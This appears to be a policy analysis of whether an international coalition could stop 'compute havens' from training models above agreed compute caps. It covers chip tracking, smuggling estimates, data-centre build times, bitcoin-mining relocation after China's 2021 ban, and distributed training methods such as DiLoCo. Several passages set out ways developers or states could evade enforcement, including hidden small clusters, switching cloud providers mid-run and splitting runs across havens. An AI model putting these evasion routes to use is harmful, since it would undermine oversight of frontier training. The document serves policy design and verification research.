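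At present, Chinese customers want everything Huawei can make. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, and that Chinese factories can barely keep up. Epoch AI has seen no evidence of significant Huawei sales outside China. But if the Chinese government wanted a haven to succeed, it could send some of these chips there, leaving fewer for Chinese companies. An embargo that China didn't join would therefore work only as long as China chose not to supply the haven.

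### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises governments to concentrate on tracking chips from the factory, because a state that already has the chips could probably hide its data centres. A group of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW. Hundreds of existing data centres have more power than that, so a state could hide such a group in one of them. It could do the work of a much larger site by spreading a training run across many groups.

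Scher and Thiergart also argue that chips are closer than data centres to what an agreement would restrict. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of the electricity used by data centres goes to work other than AI. Inspectors who visited every medium-sized data centre would spend most of their time in buildings not used for AI, some of which handle government secrets. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips, so inspectors could watch all of them.

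This considerably weakens the argument that compute is easy to police because it needs large buildings. Developers build gigawatt sites because keeping the chips together is convenient, but a government that wanted to avoid detection could accept the inconvenience of spreading them out. At half their peak speed, 5,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in just over two days and 10^25 in a little over three weeks. One hidden group of that size could therefore break either of the two strictest caps, even without distributed training. If Scher and Thiergart are right, compute is easier to control than money mainly because chips are scarce, and the size of the buildings is a secondary advantage.

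They have in mind a state with resources like those of the United States or China, so a small host might find concealment harder. A haven that had never joined the agreement might not bother to hide its clusters, since inspectors would have no right to enter. In that case, tracking would help by keeping the chips from arriving.

A tracking system would have to begin with an inventory. Governments would declare their chips, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to make sure they stayed in place. The system would then add each new chip as it left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten would have officials follow it through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility. They would halt production at any factory where officials could not do this and, in the worst case, at every factory, which they consider feasible because there are so few. Scher and Thiergart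 recommend monitoring data centre construction as well, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

### Chips without a known owner

Researchers already have a rough idea of who owns the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Owners*, in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips belong to companies that Epoch AI could name, 1.12 million to Chinese owners, and 3.36 million to other or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten call these units "chips", but they are evidently H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI describes Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents as about a quarter of the world total.

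The 3.36 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI lists under "other" are unattributed rather than missing. Epoch AI estimates total sales, subtracts what it can attribute to the largest companies and to China, and puts nearly all of the remainder in this category. It says the category includes smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, research laboratories, and projects backed by governments outside the United States. One of the cloud companies, CoreWeave, supplies OpenAI and has 850 MW of capacity in publicly known data centres. At about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, CoreWeave alone would account for a quarter of the category.

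Accounting errors also affect the remainder. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, which had inflated "other" by about a million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, and that on the order of a million chips would be left, which is about the size of Epoch's correction.

But the figure of 15.7 million chips is uncertain, because nobody traced individual chips to their owners. For Nvidia's biggest customers, Epoch AI divided up Nvidia's reported revenue using analysts' estimates and the customers' own spending figures. The database does not record which country the chips are in, and it counts chips that an AI developer rents from a cloud company as the cloud company's. A chip with a well-known American owner could therefore be in a haven, training a model for someone else. Inspectors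 would need manufacturers and owners to provide serial numbers and addresses.

### Smuggling to China

The American embargo on China, which has covered advanced AI chips since October 2022, is the best test of whether governments can deny chips to a determined buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

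Earlier estimates were lower but overlap with this one. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. Using this and other evidence, it estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

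Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it added up public allegations about chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It adjusted this down for allegations that might be false and up for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. Second, it estimated the number of sellers in China and how much each one sold, which gave about 700,000. The two results agree fairly well, but the first depends heavily on a guess, based partly on research into tax evasion, that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggling. The estimate therefore can't show whether smuggled chips are easier or harder to detect than hidden money, because it partly assumes that the two are similar.

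Two cases account for about 90% of the alleged volume. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment of three people connected to the American server manufacturer Super Micro, one of them a co-founder, over AI servers worth $2.5 billion. FDD (2026), a think tank, calls the case a major success for law enforcement and notes that the indictment does not name the company. Prosecutors say servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone, and they suggest most of the rest did too. If all the servers arrived, they would add up to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. A single cluster of that size could exceed the loosest proposed cap in less than three months.

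The other large case comes from Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. As Epoch AI recounts, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, describes a web of owners behind the company who may have ties to China. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did. Even so, Nvidia could compare its customer's imports with the chips on site, a simple form of tracking, but only because the customer let Nvidia count them.

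The other cases on Epoch AI's list of allegations from 2024 and 2025 are much smaller. The next largest involves about 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the case of a company called Hao Global, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

Customs records also suggest that smuggling is widespread. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, though differences in how the two countries record trade could explain some of it.

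A haven that received as many chips as smugglers have brought into China could fill six clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents. But smuggling would probably be harder for a haven than it has been for Chinese buyers. The United States has allowed companies in Malaysia, Singapore and many other countries to buy the chips it denies to China, so smugglers have had a large legal market to buy from. The tax treaties of 2009 had a similar weakness, since depositors could move their money to a haven without a treaty. If every new chip had to go to a monitored facility, smugglers would have far fewer places to get them. They would also be working against the United States and China, whereas today it is legal to sell the smuggled chips inside China.

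The embargo has probably had a large effect despite the leaks. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and only about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. American companies might well have bought more than Chinese ones even without the embargo, so we can't attribute the whole difference to it.

### Checking where chips are

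Export controls give governments no way to track a chip after its first sale. Ansari pointed out in April 2026 that the controls assume governments can check who is using a chip and notice when someone diverts it through a third country, but include no technical means of doing either.

The United States has instead asked other governments to help. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said that the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received, and that he had formed a task force to tighten the rules (Fortune, 2025). A compute haven's government would have little reason to help.

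Location verification on the chip would depend less on the host. In Scher and Thiergart's design, a chip would answer messages from servers in known places and sign each answer with a secret key. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer would prove that the chip was within a certain distance of the server. But anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer from somewhere the chip isn't. Scher and Thiergart therefore think chips would probably need better tamper protection before governments could rely on this method. Until then, they would use inspectors and cameras, which need access to the site.

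Chips that enforce limits on their own use are further away. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take four years after companies had developed them for enough to come into use. By then the supply chain may be less concentrated, which would make it harder to require the controls in every chip.

Knowing a chip's location would not stop anyone from using it. If 20,000 chips sold to a company in Singapore began reporting locations in a haven, the coalition would know that the buyer had broken its promise and could refuse to sell it more, but the chips it already had would keep working.

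### Chips already abroad

A coalition could watch the factories that make chips, and money has no equivalent, but dollar clearing is in one respect a stronger chokepoint than the chip supply chain. An international bank makes dollar payments every day, so losing access hurts it immediately. A data centre needs its chip supplier mainly to expand or replace old hardware. If Nvidia stopped deliveries tomorrow, chips already in a haven could continue to train models for years.

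How much an embargo achieves therefore depends on how many chips the haven already has. If 72% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and 10% in China, about 18% is everywhere else. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, that is about 3.6 million, enough for 36 clusters of 100,000. These chips are spread over many countries and owners, and most of the countries would probably join an agreement that the United States and China supported. But a single country that had imported 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, as envisaged under the American partnership with the United Arab Emirates, could stay out of the agreement and still have several clusters large enough to exceed the loosest cap.

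The stock is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 alone is larger than the world stock that Koopmanschap and Barten report. Every year without an agreement therefore leaves many more chips in countries that might later become havens.

Rapid growth would help a coalition whose main aim was to stay ahead of a haven. After two years of growth at the current rate, the haven's old stock, relative to what other countries were buying, would be about a sixth of what it was at the start. But working old chips could still put the haven over a fixed cap. To enforce a cap, the coalition would have to bring existing chips under inspection at the start or persuade the host government to give them up.

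## How fast hardware, staff and work can move compared with money

A developer could copy a finished model to a haven in under an hour, but building a large data centre there would usually take two years or more. A coalition's chance of acting in time therefore depends on what the developer still has to move. If the haven already has a suitable cluster, the developer only needs to send data and instructions, which travel about as fast as money.

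The times for new sites in this table come from construction records and forecasts. The others are rough estimates.

| What moves | Typical time | What usually takes longest |
|---|---|---|
| Money, by bank transfer | Minutes to a few days | Checks by the banks |
| A finished model | Minutes to hours | The internet connection |
| A training job, to a rented cluster already running | Days to weeks | Finding enough free chips |
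| Staff | Days to months | Recruitment and visas |
| Chips, to a building that already has power | Four to six months | Installing and connecting them |
| A new large site | One to four years | Getting electricity |

### Building a new site

In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest American sites take 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power, enough for roughly three quarters of a million H100-equivalents. The fastest was Colossus 2, which xAI expected to finish in 12 months. Several of these dates were forecasts, and at least one was too optimistic. Epoch AI had expected Stargate Abilene to pass 1 GW in July 2026, but its *Changelog* for April put the site at only about 300 MW and moved the opening of the last two buildings from July to November.

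Smaller sites are not necessarily quicker to build. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a typical large developer needs 22 months to take a 100 MW data centre from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Reaching full capacity takes about another year, and the estimates exclude early planning and permits.

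Getting power to a data center usually takes longer than constructing the building. Lovely (2026) reports in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* that builders can put up the shell in 18 to 24 months in most American markets, while the average wait for power is four years. Many developers avoid part of this wait by generating their own electricity on site, often with gas turbines.

An existing building can save a lot of time. BOND, an investment firm, repeats xAI's claim to have built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days inside a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. That stage had about 100,000 H100s, enough to exceed the loosest proposed cap after running for about four months. A haven with an empty factory and spare electricity might therefore have a forbidden model within a year of the chips' arrival.

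### Whether enforcement can keep up

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100 MW data centre to see what matters most to developers when they choose a country. In the United States, a one-year delay would cost the owner $543 million out of a total value of about $10 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, and losing the usual state tax incentives would cost $338 million. Delay is expensive because a working site earns nearly $200 million a month. Chips make up most of the cost of a data centre, but their prices are similar everywhere. The model relies on public data and many debatable assumptions, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider the ranking more reliable than the individual figures.

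Unlike a financial haven, a compute haven would therefore attract developers more with spare electricity and quick permits than with low taxes. However, the model compares countries where the data centre is legal. A developer whose project is banned at home would accept a slow host country, since the alternative is not to build. For the same reason, a coalition couldn't expect to deter such a developer with delays alone, especially as a year's delay takes only about 5% off the value of the site.

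Delay is more useful for giving the coalition time to take other measures. Two years is much longer than a bank transfer takes, but it is short for diplomacy. The first automatic exchange of bank data came four years after the G20 endorsed the idea. If a coalition began negotiating sanctions only when satellite images showed land being cleared, the cluster could be running before the members agreed. A coalition that had agreed on penalties in advance could put pressure on the host, the builder and the equipment suppliers before the site was usable.

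Announcements would be a poor guide to which projects deserved that pressure. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that the data company Sightline Climate found up to 11 GW of capacity that developers had announced for 2026 but showed no sign of building. A coalition would usually have to wait for construction to begin, but this would use up little of the time it had to act.

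The bigger problem is that developers would get advance warning too. Long construction times help a coalition only with sites that don't exist yet, and governments would probably negotiate a compute cap in public for years. Before the rules took effect, a developer who expected to dislike them could finish a site in a country that was unlikely to join.

### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is the best natural experiment on how quickly owners can move computing hardware abroad. Mining machines compete by making guesses, and the number of guesses the whole network makes per second is called its hashrate. Analysts can estimate the hashrate from bitcoin's public records, so they could see almost immediately what happened to the world's mining capacity.

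Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, a report for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that the world hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021. This was roughly China's share just before it banned mining, so nearly all Chinese miners seem to have switched off together. By late December, about six months later, the hashrate had almost returned to its old level, according to the Cambridge Centre's *Bitcoin mining – an (un)surprising resurgence?* (2022). The industry made up for the loss partly by moving machines and probably partly by installing new ones.

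Rauchs gives the shares of the three countries that gained most:

| Country | Share of world hashrate, April 2021 | Share, August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11% |

These shares overstate the growth, because the world total had shrunk. But American mining did increase by more than 60% between June and August.

The machines are harder to follow. fDi Intelligence, a business magazine, cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found 14 large mining companies had moved more than two million machines out of China. According to Notebookcheck's summary of the investigation, 205,000 went to Russia, 87,849 to Kazakhstan and 87,200 to the United States. These add up to less than a fifth of the two million, so it is unclear where most of the machines went.

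Some companies moved quickly because they had prepared. Cryptonary reported that BIT Mining had already committed $9.33 million to a site in Kazakhstan when the crackdown spread, and that it expected to have 2,600 machines there by 1 July. The company planned to ship the rest over the following quarters.

Kazakhstan welcomed the miners until it ran short of electricity. By November some were leaving for Russia and the United States, Fortune (2021) reported. BitFuFu, which had shipped 80,000 machines from China to Kazakhstan, decided to move its rented-out machines again, this time to North America, according to Forkast. The Kazakh government raised taxes on mining and began cracking down on unregistered miners. A compute haven's government might also stop welcoming a cluster if it competed with the country's citizens for electricity.

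Much of the mining in China resumed, or had never stopped for long. China's reported share of world mining was zero in July and August 2021, 22% in September, and still 21% the next January. The Cambridge Centre estimates each country's share from the internet addresses of miners who pool their earnings, and a miner can disguise an address with a virtual private network (VPN). The Centre doubts that anyone could have built so many hidden mines in a month, and thinks it more likely that many miners had carried on secretly behind foreign addresses, then became confident enough to use Chinese ones. In August 2021, Ireland and Germany each appeared to have more than 4% of the world's mining, although researchers knew of almost none there.

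So some of the apparent move abroad that summer was probably mining that had restarted in China. But a VPN can't change the world total, so its 38% fall means that most Chinese machines did stop for a while. Those that restarted often used off-grid electricity at small, scattered sites.

China still had 12.2% of the world's hashrate in the third quarter of 2026, the third-largest share, according to *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). The authorities are still trying to stop mining. Chinese capacity has fallen by about a fifth since late 2025, and ForkLog reports that analysts link part of the decline to raids in Xinjiang in December, although a lower bitcoin price has also led miners elsewhere to switch off machines. China has a powerful police force and controls its own electricity grid, advantages that a coalition would not have inside a haven.

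### Why an AI cluster is harder to move

The chips would be the easiest part to move. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so 100,000 H100s in their servers would weigh around 1,600 tonnes. They would fit on about 16 large cargo planes, and a developer with enough planes could move them in days.

Setting them up again would take much longer, because the chips in a training cluster work together, while mining machines work separately. A miner who has moved half his machines can earn half his usual income with an ordinary internet connection, but a developer who has moved half a cluster also has to rebuild the network that connects the chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes a standard design for 8,192 chips in which 256 switches connect to another 36. Between racks of servers, copper cables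 work over only about 3 metres and the usual optical cables over about 50, so the racks have to stand close together in a precise layout. Epoch AI allows five months between a building getting its roof and starting operation, for installing the racks, connecting the network and finishing the interior.

AI clusters also need a steadier power supply. Ethan Vera of the mining company Luxor told Philpot that mines can switch off instantly when electricity is short, which the AI sites replacing them can't yet do. A grid operator can therefore fit a mine into a weak grid more easily than a cluster of the same size.

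An old cryptocurrency mine can save an AI developer time, because it already has land and a power connection. Philpot reports that publicly listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing. Paraguay, Oman and Ethiopia are among the ten largest mining countries, and a developer might convert a mine there faster than it could build a new site. The developer would still have to install cooling and networking for AI chips.

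In 2021, China wanted to get rid of cryptocurrency mining and let the companies export their machines, so six months is a reasonable guide to how fast large numbers of machines can move when nobody tries to keep them in. A coalition that wanted to prevent forbidden training everywhere would instead try to stop AI chips from leaving its members' territory, so moving a cluster out of a member country would probably mean smuggling it.

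### Who has to be on site

We don't have a good count of the people who can build or run a frontier cluster, but most of those with experience probably work in the United States or China, where most of the chips are. The experience is also concentrated in a few companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that the most advanced AI research happened at the largest cloud and technology companies or in partnership with them.

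Building a large site takes grid engineers, construction managers, and civil, mechanical and electrical engineers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that even the United States may run short of them. A small haven would have to recruit many of these people abroad, which may be expensive if the place is dangerous. After the war with Iran reached the Gulf, some data centre developers in the region changed their rules on working in person, and one analyst expected employers to add hazard pay.

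An engineer can fly to a haven in a day, and the host government would presumably be glad to issue a visa, so any serious obstacle would have to come from the engineer's own country. Since October 2022, American citizens and residents have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and MIRI's plan would forbid helping prohibited AI projects anywhere. Such rules punish people for work they do abroad but don't stop them from leaving, and few democracies would want to ban their engineers from travelling.

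Many of the most valuable staff would not have to travel to a haven, because researchers can design a model, start a training run and monitor it over the internet. A rule against assisting foreign projects would still cover them, but to enforce it their government would have to find out about work they were doing from home.

Technicians have to be near the machines. Teague and colleagues studied this because nobody can easily repair chips in a sealed container on the seabed. Their main evidence is Meta's training of the large language model Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100 chips. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Common repairs include unplugging and reconnecting a network connector and cleaning dust off an optical fibre.

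Meta traced about 78% of the 419 interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and reported that its software dealt with nearly all the interruptions without much human help. The software could restart the training from a saved copy while leaving out the faulty server. But somebody has to repair the servers eventually, or the developer has to begin with many spares.

Ordinary servers may be able to run for years without repairs. Microsoft left 864 of them on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1% failed. However, they had no GPUs and did not have to work together on a single training run. Teague and colleagues think a rich state could make up for the lack of repairs with spare equipment and extra network links, but only at a high cost and with serious delays.

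Withdrawing foreign technicians would therefore weaken a haven's cluster only gradually, and might not stop a training run that needed just a few weeks. The host could also train local people to do the simpler repairs. It would find it harder to replace the engineers who can work out why thousands of connected chips have slowed down, though some of them could advise from abroad.

### Renting a cluster that already exists

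A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by renting chips from a cloud provider. The provider has already found the site, connected the power and hired the technicians. The developer still has to send its data and training program, but it can do so from another country.

Chinese companies have used this method to get around the American embargo on chips. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four engineers from China had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, to train a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. The chips never had to enter China. If each server had eight chips as fast as an H100, the group could have performed 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, in about five days.

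The engineers' luggage also shows that data can take longer to move than a model. A petabyte (1,000 terabytes) would take more than nine days to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so flying it may be quicker. A large collection of text is much smaller and would usually take less than a day to send.

Renting does give governments an intermediary to regulate. Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to check their customers, as Nussbaum also proposes, but also to record how much compute each customer uses and cut off those who break the rules. They think providers could probably recognise a frontier training run from billing and technical data they already have, without reading the customer's code. If that works, a provider could report a large training run while it was still running, whereas a bank reports an account only once a year.

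A provider owned and based in a haven could ignore the scheme. But the nine leading providers and technology companies that Heim and colleagues list, including Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent, are all American or Chinese. A coalition that included both countries could require these companies to apply the rules in their data centres abroad, unless the host government forbade them to comply.

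Cutting a customer off would not necessarily end the training. Developers regularly save a model's state so they can restart after a failure, as Meta did. A customer who lost access to one cluster could send the latest copy to another provider and continue training there. The move might take only days, but the customer would have to find a second cluster with enough free capacity. If the customer moved twice during a run, each of the three providers would have a record of only part of it, and perhaps none would notice that the total had passed the cap.

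### Sending the finished model

A finished model is a file of numbers. A file of a trillion numbers, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A developer could send it abroad in about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, or carry it on a hard drive that fits in a coat pocket.

The file could also stay in the haven. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that a model takes far longer to generate an answer than the answer takes to cross the world, so a company could serve customers in other countries from the data centre where it trained the model. If the haven's electricity failed or its government changed its mind, the company could move the model to another country much sooner than it could move the chips.

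In some ways a model is even more mobile than money. Someone who copies a model from Singapore to Dubai still has the original, whereas a million dollars transferred to Dubai is no longer in Singapore. The banks at both ends also have a record of the payment, while an internet company that carried the encrypted model would not know what the file was. A court can order a bank to send money back, but if it ordered a developer to return a model, it could not reliably check that the developer hadn't kept another copy.

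## Whether dispersed training and efficiency gains remove the need for a large site

A developer can already train one model at several sites thousands of kilometres apart, but together the sites need at least as many chips as a single large site would. Efficiency gains are a more serious problem for a coalition because they reduce the total number of chips needed. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model that needs a 1 GW site today will need only 10 MW in about four years, even in a haven that can't buy better chips.

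### Why training normally needs fast links

A model consists mainly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. In each training step, the chips process a batch of data and calculate a gradient, which gives the adjustment for every parameter. To share the work, a developer usually gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips have to update each other several times a second.

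A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so it is as large as the model. Suppose two sites train a model with 100 billion parameters over a connection of 100 megabits per second, which is somewhat faster than a typical home upload. At 32 bits per number, each site has to send 3.2 trillion bits after every step. That takes 32,000 seconds, or almost nine hours. If the training takes 100,000 steps, the two sites will spend about a century exchanging gradients.

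Inside a data centre the links are thousands of times faster, but communication still limits the size of a run because adding chips increases the amount of data they have to move each second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that with existing technology, developers could not efficiently complete a run above 2 × 10^28 FLOP within three months, because moving the data would take longer than the arithmetic.

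### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Most later work on training over slow connections builds on it. It works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains alone for many steps, so the copies drift apart.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference summarises everything the site has learned since the last exchange.
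4. The sites average these differences and use the result to adjust the shared model.
5. Each site takes the adjusted model and trains alone again.

The original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss of performance, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Developers can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 most important from each block. Each number took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The site added what it had left out to its next update, so the information was delayed rather than lost.

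For the two sites with a 100-billion-parameter model, these methods make an enormous difference:

| Method | Time per exchange | Number of exchanges | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient after every step | 8.9 hours | 100,000 | About 100 years |
| Full update every 30 steps | 8.9 hours | 3,333 | 3.4 years |
| Compressed update every 30 steps | 3.7 minutes | 3,333 | 8.5 days |

Exchanges would take longer with more than two sites, because each site would have to collect updates from all the others or get a combined update from a central server. But a version called Streaming DiLoCo sends the update in pieces while training continues, which keeps much of the delay from slowing training.

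The main drawback of splitting a run among sites is that it takes more compute to get an equally good model. Epoch AI infers from the experiments that a developer using eight sites needs 1.5 times as much. If the loss of efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much. With eight sites, a run that needs 1 GW at one site would need 1.5 GW in total, or nearly 190 MW per site, far above the roughly 10 MW at which detection becomes difficult.

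More recent results suggest the loss may be smaller. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, compared ordinary training with training split among eight groups of chips, for models of up to 9 billion parameters. They found no consistent difference in test scores. But scores averaged over a few tests could hide a modest loss of efficiency, and 9 billion parameters is small by current standards.

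### Training that survives the loss of a site

In the original DiLoCo, every site had to wait for the slowest one, and a breakdown anywhere could halt the run. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this wait by having a central program combine whatever updates have arrived and send the result back while the other sites keep training. A site that has been offline can copy the current model from another site and rejoin.

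Douillard and colleagues tested this by simulating 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that at least one failed every minute. The decoupled system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training with software that could drop broken equipment and continue. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes a real test in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The regions were connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centres can often get from existing internet connections.

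Google wanted a system that could cope with faulty chips, but the same method would make a training run harder to stop. Suppose a developer splits a forbidden run among data centres in four havens, and a coalition persuades one host government to switch off the power. The other three sites can continue the run more slowly, so the coalition has to persuade all four governments to stop it, rather than just one as with a single large cluster.

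Decoupled training also makes old chips more useful. In one experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained a model on two generations of Google's chips that ran at different speeds, and it was about as good as one from a system that waited for the slowest chips. MIRI expects a non-party's stock of chips to decline under an embargo, but a developer who could combine working chips from several generations and sites could delay that decline for years.

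### What dispersed runs have achieved

Several groups have trained models on computers owned by different people and connected over the internet. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call this decentralised training in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, to distinguish it from a run that one company spreads over its own data centres. The table compares three decentralised models with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster and released in 2023. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on academic subjects, on which guessing would score about 25%.

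| Model | How developers trained it | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | About 3 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | In one cluster | 70 billion | About 8 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

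Covenant-72B is the most impressive of the three. Lidin and colleagues let anyone with suitable hardware join, and used a blockchain to pay participants whose updates improved the model. At least 70 participants took part at some point, but no more than 20 contributed to any one update. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, the figure was about 82%. The 70-second average is hard to reconcile with the upload speed that Lidin and colleagues report, at which sending one compressed update should take more than two minutes. The participants' connections may have been faster than the reported speed.

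The finished model did better than Llama 2 70B on some tests and worse on others. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dispersal, but it shows that a dispersed run can produce a competent model.

The training run doesn't show that dispersal can replace a large site, because it wouldn't have needed one. Each participant normally supplied eight Nvidia B200 chips, so at full strength the whole network had about 160, which would fit in a few racks.

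Covenant-72B was the largest published run based on DiLoCo when Robi Rahman of MIRI reviewed the field in spring 2026. Epoch AI's figures imply that xAI used about a thousand times as much compute, roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, to train Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. Newer frontier models have probably used even more. A newer method, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, makes better use of slow connections than DiLoCo, but its developers tested it only on models of up to about a billion parameters.

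The computing power used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used in frontier runs has recently grown about 5-fold a year. At those rates decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they can keep growing so fast, because their organisers have to get others to contribute hardware. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough computing power at its peak for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The bitcoin network, which pays its participants, has equipment worth about $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI site. Based on these examples, Epoch AI thinks decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, but does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

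A developer backed by a haven's government would not need volunteers, so it could grow faster than these projects if it had the chips. But dispersing the training would not supply those chips. Kryś and colleagues point out that reducing communication during training does not by itself reduce the compute required. If splitting the run reduces efficiency, the developer needs more chips than it would at one site, and an embargo hurts it more.

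### Dispersal among large sites

Companies that train frontier models have a different reason to disperse, since few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity. Google and OpenAI have already used more than one data centre to train a single model. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines how far this could go, using a hypothetical 10 GW training run in the eastern United States.

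The run would use 23 sites, each beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. About 4,800 km of new fibre-optic cable would connect them in a ring. The sites would exchange full gradients after every step, as in a single building, so each link would have to carry 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Training would take at most 5% longer than at a single site. Epoch AI assumes that engineers have solved the problems of coordinating the chips inside each data centre.

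In 100 days this network could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about a hundred times as much as training Grok 4 took. But a coalition could easily detect it, because the smallest site would draw 300 MW and the network would need thousands of kilometres of new cable and thousands of specialised switches. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites as large as they can, and to disperse only when they run out of power.

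Dispersal on this scale would widen the choice of host countries for a haven. A country whose grid could not supply a gigawatt in one place might supply 200 MW at each of five sites. The coalition would see five construction sites instead of one, but it might have paid less attention to that country because of its weak grid.

### Training below the reporting limits

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman estimates that a determined developer could exceed the thresholds in current law and in the strictest proposed treaty using only clusters too small to report. He puts the hardware cost at about $2 million to $4 billion, depending on the threshold. He fitted the model behind these estimates to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, so its results for larger runs are extrapolations, and he considers the figures above 10^26 FLOP especially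 uncertain.

Rahman also rates possible countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Effect on private developers | Effect on states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low |
| Limit on the memory of unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |
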